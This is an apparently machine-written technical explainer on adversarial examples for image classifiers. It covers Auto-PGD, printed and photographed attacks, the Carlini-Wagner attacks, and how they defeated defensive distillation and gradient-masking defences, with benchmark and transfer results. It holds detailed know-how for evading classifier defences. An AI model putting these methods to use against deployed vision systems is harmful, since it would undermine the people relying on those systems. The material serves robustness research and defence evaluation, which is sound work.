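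Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so the number of iterations is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Their method, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since then. After halving, it resumes from the best image found so far. In the loop from the two-pixel example, only half the steps raise the loss, so Auto-PGD would halve the step size.

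With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 defended models. Most of the exceptions were models with misleading or vanishing gradients, for which very large steps worked best. Researchers still use Auto-PGD. For example, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) includes it among the attacks used to evaluate its models.

### Printed and photographed images

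An attacker who submits image files controls every pixel exactly, but if the attacker holds a printed picture up to a camera, the printing, lighting and camera all alter the pixels. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples still work after these changes.

In "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World", Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio made images with FGSM, BIM and the least-likely-class variant to fool Inception v3, using budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. They printed each image beside its original on an office printer and photographed the pages with a Nexus 5X phone in normal indoor light. They pointed the phone roughly straight at the page but did not carefully control the angle, distance or lighting. Software used codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photograph and crop each picture from it. They then ran the same network on the cropped pictures.

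For each method and budget, they ran the test on two sets of 102 images. One set was chosen at random. The other, "prefiltered" set contained only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards, with a confidence of at least 0.8 in the wrong answer. This set represents an attacker who checks the digital images first and prints only the most promising ones.

Their main measure was the destruction rate. It counts only images that the network classifies correctly in their original form and wrongly after the attack, and gives the share of these that it classifies correctly again once photographed. A high rate is therefore bad for the attacker. The results for ε = 16 were:

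| Method | Accuracy on adversarial files (random set) | Accuracy on photographs of them (random set) | Destruction rate (random set) | Destruction rate (prefiltered set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely-class variant | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Photographing the images reversed the order of the three methods. The least-likely-class variant was by far the most effective on image files but the least effective on photographs. FGSM remained almost as effective as before. The network misclassified about 64% of the photographed FGSM images, compared with 20% of photographs of the originals. Photography undid more of the attacks when the perturbation budget was smaller. At ε = 2, the destruction rates on the randomly chosen images were 61.1% for FGSM, 71.7% for BIM and 82.1% for the least-likely-class variant.

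Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the subtler changes that iterative methods make, which depend on the exact values of many pixels together. Results on prefiltered images, chosen because the digital attack had succeeded on them with high confidence, support this explanation. Prefiltering helped FGSM, but at ε = 16 it raised BIM's destruction rate from 40.4% to 60.0%. High confidence on the digital file was a poor sign that an iterative example would survive printing. Each test used about 100 images, so differences of a few percentage points between budgets could easily be chance, but the gap between FGSM and the least-likely-class variant is far too large to be.

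A second experiment, on 1,000 image files with ε = 16, tested some of the effects of a camera separately. Changes in brightness and contrast undid less than 5% of the FGSM and BIM examples and less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid many more, up to 80–90% of the iterative examples. FGSM's examples were again the most durable. Single-step examples also transfer somewhat better to other models, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*.

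*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls BIM the first method shown to work on printed paper, although FGSM worked better in the same experiment. In a demonstration with no measured success rate, Kurakin and colleagues also showed some of their prints to an image-recognition app that ran a different model, and the app misclassified them.

None of the three attacks accounted for the printer or the camera, so the results are a lower limit on what a physical attack can achieve. Later attackers built these effects into the optimisation. According to *AdvScene* (2026), the common approach is to sample random rotations, sizes, positions and lighting conditions while computing the example, so that the result works across all of them. The digital image still differs greatly from what a camera records. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning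 and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared three digital patches with photographs of their printed versions and found that, on average, 99.34% of the pixels differed. It recommends optimising such patches on what the camera records.

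## The Carlini-Wagner attack: searching for the smallest change

FGSM and BIM raise the loss as far as they can within a fixed perturbation budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead searches for the smallest change to the image that makes the model output a class the attacker has chosen. Carlini and Wagner used its L2, L0 and L∞ versions to break defensive distillation, a defence that had appeared to stop almost every attack.

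### From a constraint to a sum

For an image x and a target class t, the attacker wants to solve this problem:

minimise D(x, x + δ)
such that C(x + δ) = t and every pixel of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

D is the distance between the two images, and C(x) is the class that the model assigns to x. Gradient-based optimisers can't use C directly because it stays constant over wide regions and then jumps to another class, so it has no useful gradient to follow.

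Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition on C with a function f that is zero or negative when the model outputs t and positive otherwise. They then move f into the quantity to minimise:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c·f(x + δ)

The positive constant c sets the weight of reaching the target class relative to staying close to the original. The two problems are equivalent in that they have the same solution for some value of c.

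After comparing seven candidates for f, they chose the logit gap:

f(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, 0)

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i, so f is how far the highest logit among the other classes exceeds the target's. If the target is cat and the logits for dog, parrot and cat are 2, 1 and 0, f is 2. Once cat has the highest logit, f is zero and only the distance is left to minimize.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had also minimised a weighted sum of a distance and a loss, but they used cross-entropy as the loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) identifies the switch to this margin loss as the only difference between the two formulations.

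### A linear example

Suppose a model's logit for "dog" exceeds its logit for "parrot" by 1.8, and that this gap changes linearly with the pixels, with a gradient whose L2 norm is 3. If the attacker moves the image an L2 distance s in the direction that shrinks the gap fastest, the gap becomes 1.8 − 3s. It reaches zero at s = 0.6, so 0.6 is the smallest change that closes the gap.

With squared L2 distance, the attack minimises

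s² + c·max(1.8 − 3s, 0)

While the gap is positive, the slope of this sum is 2s − 3c, so the minimum is at s = 1.5c.

| c | Distance moved | Remaining logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0 |

When c is below 0.4, the attack stops before the boundary between the classes, because moving further would increase s² by more than it would reduce the other term. At 0.4 it reaches the boundary. A larger c doesn't move the minimum any further, because f is zero beyond the boundary and s² keeps growing.

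At exactly 0.6 the two logits are equal, so the image is on the edge of being a parrot. An attacker who wants a more confident mistake can replace the zero in f with −κ:

f(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

The optimiser can then keep lowering the loss until the target leads by κ. With κ = 1.2, the example requires a distance of 1.0 and a c of at least 2/3. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they want the smallest change and raise it when they want examples that transfer to other models.

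### Keeping pixels valid

The optimiser must also keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of doing this.

- **Clipping after each step.** The attack takes an ordinary gradient step and then clips the pixels, as BIM does. This can work badly with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, because clipping changes the image without the optimiser taking account of it.
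- **Clipping inside the loss.** The optimiser can move pixels outside the range, but f receives a clipped copy of the image. If a pixel drifts to 1.3, f treats it as 1, and a small change to it has no effect on f. The gradient is then zero and the pixel can get stuck.
- **Changing the variable.** The attack writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises w. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any value of w gives a valid pixel. A w of 0 gives 0.5, a w of 1 gives 0.88 and a w of 3 gives 0.998.

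With the change of variable, a pixel always responds to changes in w, though less so near black or white. A pixel of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner adjust the factor of ½ very slightly.

### Why the attack compares logits

Carlini and Wagner tested all 21 combinations of loss and pixel method on 1,000 MNIST instances. These are the results for randomly chosen target classes. Each entry gives the mean size of the successful changes, followed by the success rate:

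| Loss | Change of variable | Clipping inside the loss | Clipping after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| Probability gap | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| Probability gap, smoothed | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Logarithmic loss on the target's probability | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
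| Logit gap | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| Logit gap, smoothed | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

(Carlini and Wagner label the sizes as L2 distortion, but they are close to the squares of the distances they report for the finished attack. Their printed formula for the logarithmic loss takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so its exact form is uncertain.)

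The choice of loss mattered more than the method of keeping pixel values in range. The three losses based directly on probabilities often failed, and their few low average changes cover only the easier cases in which they succeeded. Cross-entropy, which earlier work had most often recommended, always succeeded but needed larger changes than the logit gap. With the logit gap, clipping after each step worked almost as well as a change of variable, and Carlini and Wagner used the change of variable.

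The probability-based losses did badly because no single value of c suits the whole search. Carlini and Wagner followed straight lines from original images to their adversarial examples and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly. The target's probability therefore followed an S-shaped curve, nearly flat around the original image and steep near the boundary. The average gradient of a probability-based loss was about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to move the search away from the original image is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large near the boundary.

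Carlini and Wagner extend this argument to cross-entropy, where it fits less well. The logarithm keeps the gradient large when the target's probability is close to zero, and attacks using cross-entropy succeeded every time.

An unnecessarily large c left the minimum at 0.6 in the linear example, but on a real network it makes the minimum harder to find. The first steps follow the direction in which f falls fastest, and the distance has almost no effect on them. On a curved surface, that direction may lead to an adversarial example much further away than the nearest one, and the search may never reach the nearest one. Ordinary gradient descent can overshoot even in the linear case. With a step size of 0.01 and c = 100, the first step covers a distance of 3, five times what the attack needs.

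### Running the search

Carlini and Wagner found the best c by trial. For the logit gap on MNIST, they tried values from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a change within 5% of the best one found at any c, and in 98% of cases the change was within 30%.

The L2 attack therefore uses a binary search for the smallest successful c. In the linear example, a search between 0 and 1 would try 0.5, which succeeds, then 0.25 and 0.375, which fail, and then 0.4375, which succeeds. Each round halves the remaining interval, so twenty rounds narrow it to a width of about a millionth.

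For each c, the attack runs Adam, a form of gradient descent that averages recent gradients and adjusts the step size separately for each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good examples but took much longer. Adam usually came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps, but when comparing losses, Carlini and Wagner allowed 10,000 steps in each of 20 rounds, or up to 200,000 steps for one image and one target.

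Gradient descent can still settle in a poor local minimum. To reduce this risk, the attack can start from several random points around the original image, all no farther from it than the closest adversarial example found so far. PGD uses random starts for the same reason, but picks them within a fixed maximum distance of the image.

The optimiser treats pixel values as continuous, so the attacker has to round the result to the 256 levels of an 8-bit image. Rounding hardly affects FGSM with ε = 0.1, but the Carlini-Wagner attack's changes can be so small that rounding undoes them. When that happened, Carlini and Wagner adjusted one pixel at a time until the attack worked again, and this repair never failed.

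### The L0 version: freezing pixels

The L0 norm counts changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner instead run the L2 attack repeatedly on fewer and fewer pixels:

1. Allow the L2 attack to change every pixel and find an adversarial example.
2. Estimate how much each pixel contributed by multiplying its change by its element of the gradient of f.
3. Freeze the pixel that contributed least at its original value.
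4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution.
5. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last example that worked.

The gradient matters in step 2 because a large change to a pixel can have little effect. A pixel that changed by 0.3 with a gradient magnitude of 0.1 contributed about 0.03, while one that changed by 0.05 with a gradient magnitude of 2 contributed about 0.1. Choosing pixels only by the size of their change produced examples with 1.5 times as many altered pixels.

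The procedure ends with a set of pixels that it could not reduce further, though a smaller set may exist. In this version, c starts very low, for example at 0.0001, and doubles until the L2 attack succeeds.

### The L∞ version: a shrinking threshold

The L∞ norm depends only on the largest change, which makes direct optimisation unstable. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.500 and 0.499. The norm penalises only the first change, so the next step may shrink it and enlarge the second. The step after that may do the reverse, so the search oscillates without progress.

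Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every change larger than a threshold τ:

minimise c·f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

Carlini and Wagner's printed formula omits the absolute value, without which large negative changes would not be penalized. The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack finds an example in which every change is below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that example. It stops when it can no longer keep all the changes below τ. Lowering τ from 1 to below 8/255 takes 33 reductions.

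### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) adapted distillation, a method for compressing networks in which a small network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one. Their version, defensive distillation, is meant to make the second network harder to fool, and both networks have the same architecture.

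The method divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax. At T = 100, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330, instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The defender follows these steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, using the ordinary labels.
2. Record its output probabilities for each training image. An untidy 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
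3. Train a second network at the same temperature, using those probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues expected the probability labels to stop the second network from fitting its training images too closely, making it smoother and less sensitive to small changes. They tested it with a saliency-map attack, which used gradients to pick up to 112 pixels and changed each by a large amount. At T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. FGSM seemed to fail as well. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that its success rate on MNIST with ε = 0.3 fell from 88.03% to below 1.5%.

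The gradients had almost disappeared for most CIFAR-10 test images. Their mean size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had become less sensitive to its input.

Carlini and Wagner found a less encouraging cause in the size of the logits. A network trained at T = 100 has to produce logits about 100 times as large to give confident answers. In their measurements, the L1 norm of the logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the logits are no longer scaled down before the softmax, and 32-bit arithmetic often rounds the gradient to zero.

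Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so it doesn't move the boundary between any two classes. In the linear example, the gap would grow from 1.8 to 180 and the norm of its gradient from 3 to 300. The attacker would still need to move the image by 0.6, but the required c would fall from 0.4 to 0.004, which the binary search would find. Inflating the logits, which stops an attack based on probabilities, therefore doesn't affect one based on the logit gap.

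Carlini and Wagner (2016) first broke defensive distillation with small changes to the saliency-map attack. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, they divided the logits by T again before computing the gradients and simplified how the attack picks pixels. The modified attack made the distilled network output the chosen class for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. It also succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, although they had tuned it for distilled ones.

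Carlini and Wagner's three new attacks succeeded on every image in both MNIST and CIFAR-10 at T = 100, in all three norms. They concluded that distillation added almost no protection. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the average L2 change rose from 0.33 to 0.60. But across an image's 3,072 colour values, a change of 0.60 is still a root-mean-square change of less than 3/255 per value. On MNIST, the distance to the nearest adversarial example had essentially no correlation with the temperature (−0.05), even though a higher temperature made the older attack fail more often.

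Vanishing gradients don't explain every failure of the older attacks. The original saliency-map attack used logits, and it failed because it treats changes in all logits as equally important. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and a very unlikely class's logit by 15, the attack doesn't change the pixel. Distillation magnifies such irrelevant differences. Papernot and McDaniel found that distillation still stopped FGSM after they divided the logits by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

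Whether an attack is targeted also matters. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler targeted gradient-sign attacks also get past defensive distillation, and attributes their success to having a target. The arithmetic supports that explanation. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the list of probabilities minus the list that represents the label. If a two-class model's probabilities round to (1, 0) and the attacker uses the correct label, the gradient is (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0). With the other class as the target, the gradient is (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), provided the software computes the loss directly from the logits.

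Attackers could also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner made high-confidence examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tried them on a distilled one. The transfer rate rose with κ and reached 100% at κ = 40. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports a similar result with FGSM, which did poorly when applied directly to distilled networks but succeeded at all three temperatures tested when the examples were made on a substitute network. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers could evade the original method and proposes a variant.

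### Defences that only hide gradients

*Practical Black-Box Attacks* describes defences of this kind as gradient masking, which leaves an attacker no useful gradients to follow but does not correct the model's mistakes. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes that an attacker can evade any such defence with examples made on another model. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients, only the class that the model outputs. It also broke defensive distillation.

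Distillation was not an isolated case. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients. New attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially, under the conditions that each defence's designers had set. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defence can hide its gradients, each with a way round it:

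- **Shattered gradients.** The defence includes a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the model normally to get its output but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence changes the input or the network at random, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
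- **Exploding or vanishing gradients.** The defence runs a long chain of computations that makes the gradient enormous or tiny. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of a different variable so that the gradient need not pass through the chain.

One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps between levels with ramps when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. When the designers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they reported 80%, but the new attack reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%. Adding the encoding lowered accuracy under the new attack because the network had trained against a weak one.

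The two defences that did not rely on hidden gradients both used adversarial training. One of them, by Mądry and colleagues, trains on PGD examples. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower its accuracy below what its designers had claimed. Adversarial training can still hide gradients if the training examples are too weak, as Tramèr and colleagues found with networks trained on single-step attacks.

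Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

- A one-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks*, a network trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 shows one of the listed signs of obfuscated gradients, which is that black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks. FGSM with ε = 0.3 fooled it 10.12% of the time when the attacker used the network's own gradients and 38.54% of the time when the examples came from a substitute network. A defence that shows none of the listed signs may still obfuscate its gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list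 may miss some cases, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises its later use as a sufficient test for defences that inject random noise.

Gradients can also vanish in models with no defence at all. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one image, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The softmax returned exactly (1, 0), and the gradient of the cross-entropy was zero. They attacked one of these networks, a ResNet-20, with Auto-PGD, first using cross-entropy and then using the difference between the two logits, which is essentially Carlini and Wagner's loss without a target:

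| L∞ budget | Accuracy under attack, cross-entropy | Accuracy under attack, logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 64.7% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 64.4% | 0% |

With cross-entropy, the network appeared to grow more robust as the budget increased, and it still classified most images correctly when the attacker could change every pixel completely. But another ResNet-20, trained only on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles, resisted attacks using either cross-entropy or the logit difference at the small budget of 8/255, so its robustness at that budget was not just a product of the cross-entropy loss.

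Other recent work has found the same problem. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a defence that compresses images worked about as well when random noise replaced part of the gradient, which suggests that the real gradient contained little useful information. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the problem in heavily quantised networks, which store their values at low precision to run on small devices. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but an attacker can make examples on a full-precision copy and transfer them to the quantised network.

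Some researchers now check for hidden gradients when they propose a defence. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the gradient's predicted slope with the measured change in the loss over very small steps, and finds close agreement. This rules out missing or incorrect gradients, but a gradient can be correct at one point and still lead an attack to a poor local maximum. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of methods for testing robustness, no single procedure yet covers all of deterministic defences, randomised defences, models that handle several kinds of input, and models that act as agents.

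## How strong the three attacks are

One attack can be stronger than another in several ways. It may succeed on more images under the same limit on the size of the change, need a smaller change to succeed on all of them, fool models that the attacker could not examine, or succeed as often with less computation. FGSM, BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack rank differently on these measures, and none of the measures shows which attack produces the most effective poisoned data.

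*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) classifies FGSM and BIM as fixed-budget attacks and the Carlini-Wagner attack as a minimum-norm attack. To compare the two kinds, researchers run a fixed-budget attack at many values of ε and keep the smallest that succeeds. If an attack can make a model misclassify an image with a change of 0.012, it succeeds on that image at every budget of 0.012 or more, so a list of the smallest successful changes also gives the success rate at any fixed budget.

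The sizes of two attacks' changes can be compared directly only if they are measured in the same norm. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack changed CIFAR-10 images by an average of 0.33 in L2 norm, and their L∞ attack by an average of 0.013 in L∞ norm, but the smaller figure doesn't mean the L∞ attack is stronger. An L2 change of 0.33 is about 0.006 per colour value if spread evenly over all 3,072 values, and 0.33 if it falls on just one. An L∞ change of 0.013 can have an L2 norm from 0.013, if only one value changes, to 0.72, if every value changes by the full 0.013.

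### The original comparison

Carlini and Wagner wrote their own versions of FGSM and BIM and compared them with their L∞ attack. All three attacks were targeted. For FGSM and BIM, they searched for the smallest ε that produced the target class, with BIM's step size fixed at 1/256. They used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly. Any change counted as a success, however large, so a failure means that no value of ε worked. These are the success rates and mean L∞ changes for randomly chosen target classes:

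| Data | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 42%, 0.26 | 100%, 0.19 | 100%, 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51%, 0.029 | 100%, 0.014 | 100%, 0.013 |
| ImageNet | 2%, 0.064 | 99%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.006 |

FGSM did badly because changing ε only changes how far the image moves along a fixed line. With 1,000 classes, that line rarely crosses the region of the target class. BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack can both adjust their direction towards the target at each step, and on CIFAR-10 the difference between them was only 0.001, about a quarter of one 8-bit brightness level.

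The means cover only successful attacks, which makes an attack that often fails look stronger than it is. Suppose attack A succeeds on an easy image with a change of 0.01 and on a hard image with a change of 0.03, while attack B succeeds only on the easy image, with a change of 0.015. Attack B has the lower mean, 0.015 against 0.02, although it did worse on both images. FGSM's mean of 0.029 on CIFAR-10 leaves out the 49% of images on which it failed, so it probably understates how far behind FGSM was.

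The ranking also depends on how hard the target class is to reach. Carlini and Wagner attacked every wrong class (or 100 of them on ImageNet) and recorded results for the easiest and the hardest. For the hardest class on CIFAR-10, FGSM succeeded 1% of the time, while BIM needed a mean change of 0.023 and the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 0.019. For the least likely class on ImageNet, FGSM never succeeded, and BIM needed changes of 0.03, about three times the 0.01 needed by the Carlini-Wagner attack.

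The Carlini-Wagner attack had little or no advantage with easy targets. For the easiest class on CIFAR-10, BIM needed a smaller change than Carlini-Wagner (0.0078 against 0.0092). This is the only case in Carlini and Wagner's L∞ results where an older attack did better, although their summary says their attacks found closer examples throughout. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, all three methods always succeeded with a mean change of 0.004. No attack could have done better, because this is about 1/255, a single 8-bit step.

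Carlini and Wagner also wrote that they could give an ImageNet picture any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes its brightness by one level. The changes they reported were larger on average, about 1.5 levels for a random class and 2.5 for the least likely one, so the claim can hold only for some pictures and classes.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks had a much clearer lead in the L2 and L0 norms than in L∞. In L2, their attack needed a mean change of 0.17 on CIFAR-10 to reach the easiest class, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, an untargeted method that treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary and repeats. In L0, their attack changed an average of 16 MNIST pixels to reach a random class, while the saliency-map attack changed at least 45. They described their L∞ attack as comparable in quality to earlier work but more often successful.

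The smaller changes take more computation. The Carlini-Wagner attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, and about 10 times slower than BIM. Carlini and Wagner gave no exact times, because they had written only some of the attacks to process hundreds of images in parallel. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is no obstacle to an attacker with a few chosen images. Running time matters more to a defender who has to attack every training image repeatedly.

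### The same computation for every attack

The AttackBench benchmark limits each attack to a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. Cinà and colleagues used it to test 102 implementations of 20 attacks, all untargeted, on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models.

They scored each attack by plotting the model's accuracy against the budget ε. A stronger attack lowers accuracy sooner and leaves a smaller area under the curve. They compared this area with that of an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest change that any attack in the benchmark found for each image:

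score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the model's clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero, A is the area for the attack under test and A* is the area for the best attack. With ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 0.1, A = 0.04 and A* = 0.03, the score is 0.05/0.06, or 83%. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0.

A targeted version of Auto-PGD was the best L∞ attack, averaging 97.6% over five CIFAR-10 models. BIM averaged 94.6%, FGSM 62.9% and the Carlini-Wagner attack 62.5%. The Carlini-Wagner figure comes from a library version that ranked among the worst performers in the benchmark. Another library's version scored 81.4% on one model and 0.6% on another, so some of the weakness is probably due to the code rather than the method.

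The Carlini-Wagner attack did much better in L2, the norm in which it is most often used. These are the scores of the best implementation of each attack, with FGSM and BIM adapted to L2:

| CIFAR-10 model | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.5% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| Certified defence | 45.6% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 25.6% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
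| Defence that hides gradients | 38.6% | 82.2% | 79.0% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 36.0% | 95.3% | 95.5% |

On all five models, BIM beat the Carlini-Wagner attack or came within 0.2 percentage points of it. This doesn't contradict Carlini and Wagner's results, because their attack already had little advantage over BIM in untargeted attacks, which are the easy case. The limit of 2,000 passes also cut the Carlini-Wagner attack's search short, since most implementations allow 10,000 steps for each of several values of c. The attack is therefore most useful for hard targets and for attackers who have time for a longer search.

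In these tests, FGSM used about 40 forward and 20 backward passes, including the search for the smallest ε, while BIM used nearly all the passes it was allowed. FGSM achieves a lot for so little computation, but it cannot use more.

The choice of software can matter as much as the choice of attack. Under the L1 norm, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original version and about 26% in another library, where it restarted five times by default and ran out of passes. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that such small differences can drastically change how robust a model appears. A defence may therefore look strong only because its designers tested it with a poor implementation of the attack.

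### Transfer to other models

An attacker without access to the target's gradients needs examples that transfer from another model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues made examples from 1,000 ImageNet images on each of four networks and tried them on the other three. Two were copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, one was Inception v3 with a different activation function, and one was Inception v4. Each pixel value could change by at most 16 on the 0-to-255 scale.

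Two rates measure transfer. The transfer rate covers only examples that had already fooled the source network, as if the attacker had checked them first, while the error rate covers all the examples.

| Attack | Error rate on the source network | Transfer rate to other networks | Error rate on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| BIM | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
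| BIM, least likely class | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

The attacks' ranking on the source network reverses on the other networks. The least-likely-class attack almost never failed on the source network but hardly transferred to the others. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of unmodified images, so the attack added only about 5 to 13 percentage points to the error rate.

The difference between FGSM and ordinary BIM is less clear. FGSM leads by 10 to 20 points on most transfer rates, but the error rates are only a few points apart. One likely reason is that BIM fools the source network on more images, including harder ones that are less likely to fool a second network. An attacker who sends every image would therefore gain little by choosing FGSM. But FGSM keeps a clear lead on a stricter test, which counts an error only if the correct class is not among the network's five best guesses.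 On that test, its error rates on other networks are 22–30%, against 13–19% for BIM.

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit by exploiting details of the source network that other networks don't share. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) supports this with a proof that many tiny steps produce larger interactions between pixel changes than one large step of the same total length. With larger interactions, the effect of altering one pixel depends more on changes to the others, and a different network is less likely to respond to the same combination.

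*Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) also found that FGSM examples transferred better than those of plain BIM (iterative FGSM) with four or more steps. It assumes that directions computed close to the original image transfer best, so it attributes the result to the first steps and proposes step sizes that shrink as the attack proceeds.

But the advantage doesn't extend to iterative attacks in general. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a 2017 contest in which the winners of both attack tracks used BIM with momentum and attacked several models at once. A change that fools several models is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. The winners argued that one-step attacks underfit, because the linear approximation fails over large distances. With momentum and several target models, an iterative attack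 can keep the strength of many steps and still transfer well.

A higher κ can make Carlini-Wagner examples transfer better, as it did against distilled networks. Between two ordinary MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the data, the transfer rate rose roughly linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. With κ = 0, the attack stops at the source network's class boundary, which is rarely in exactly the same place as another network's.

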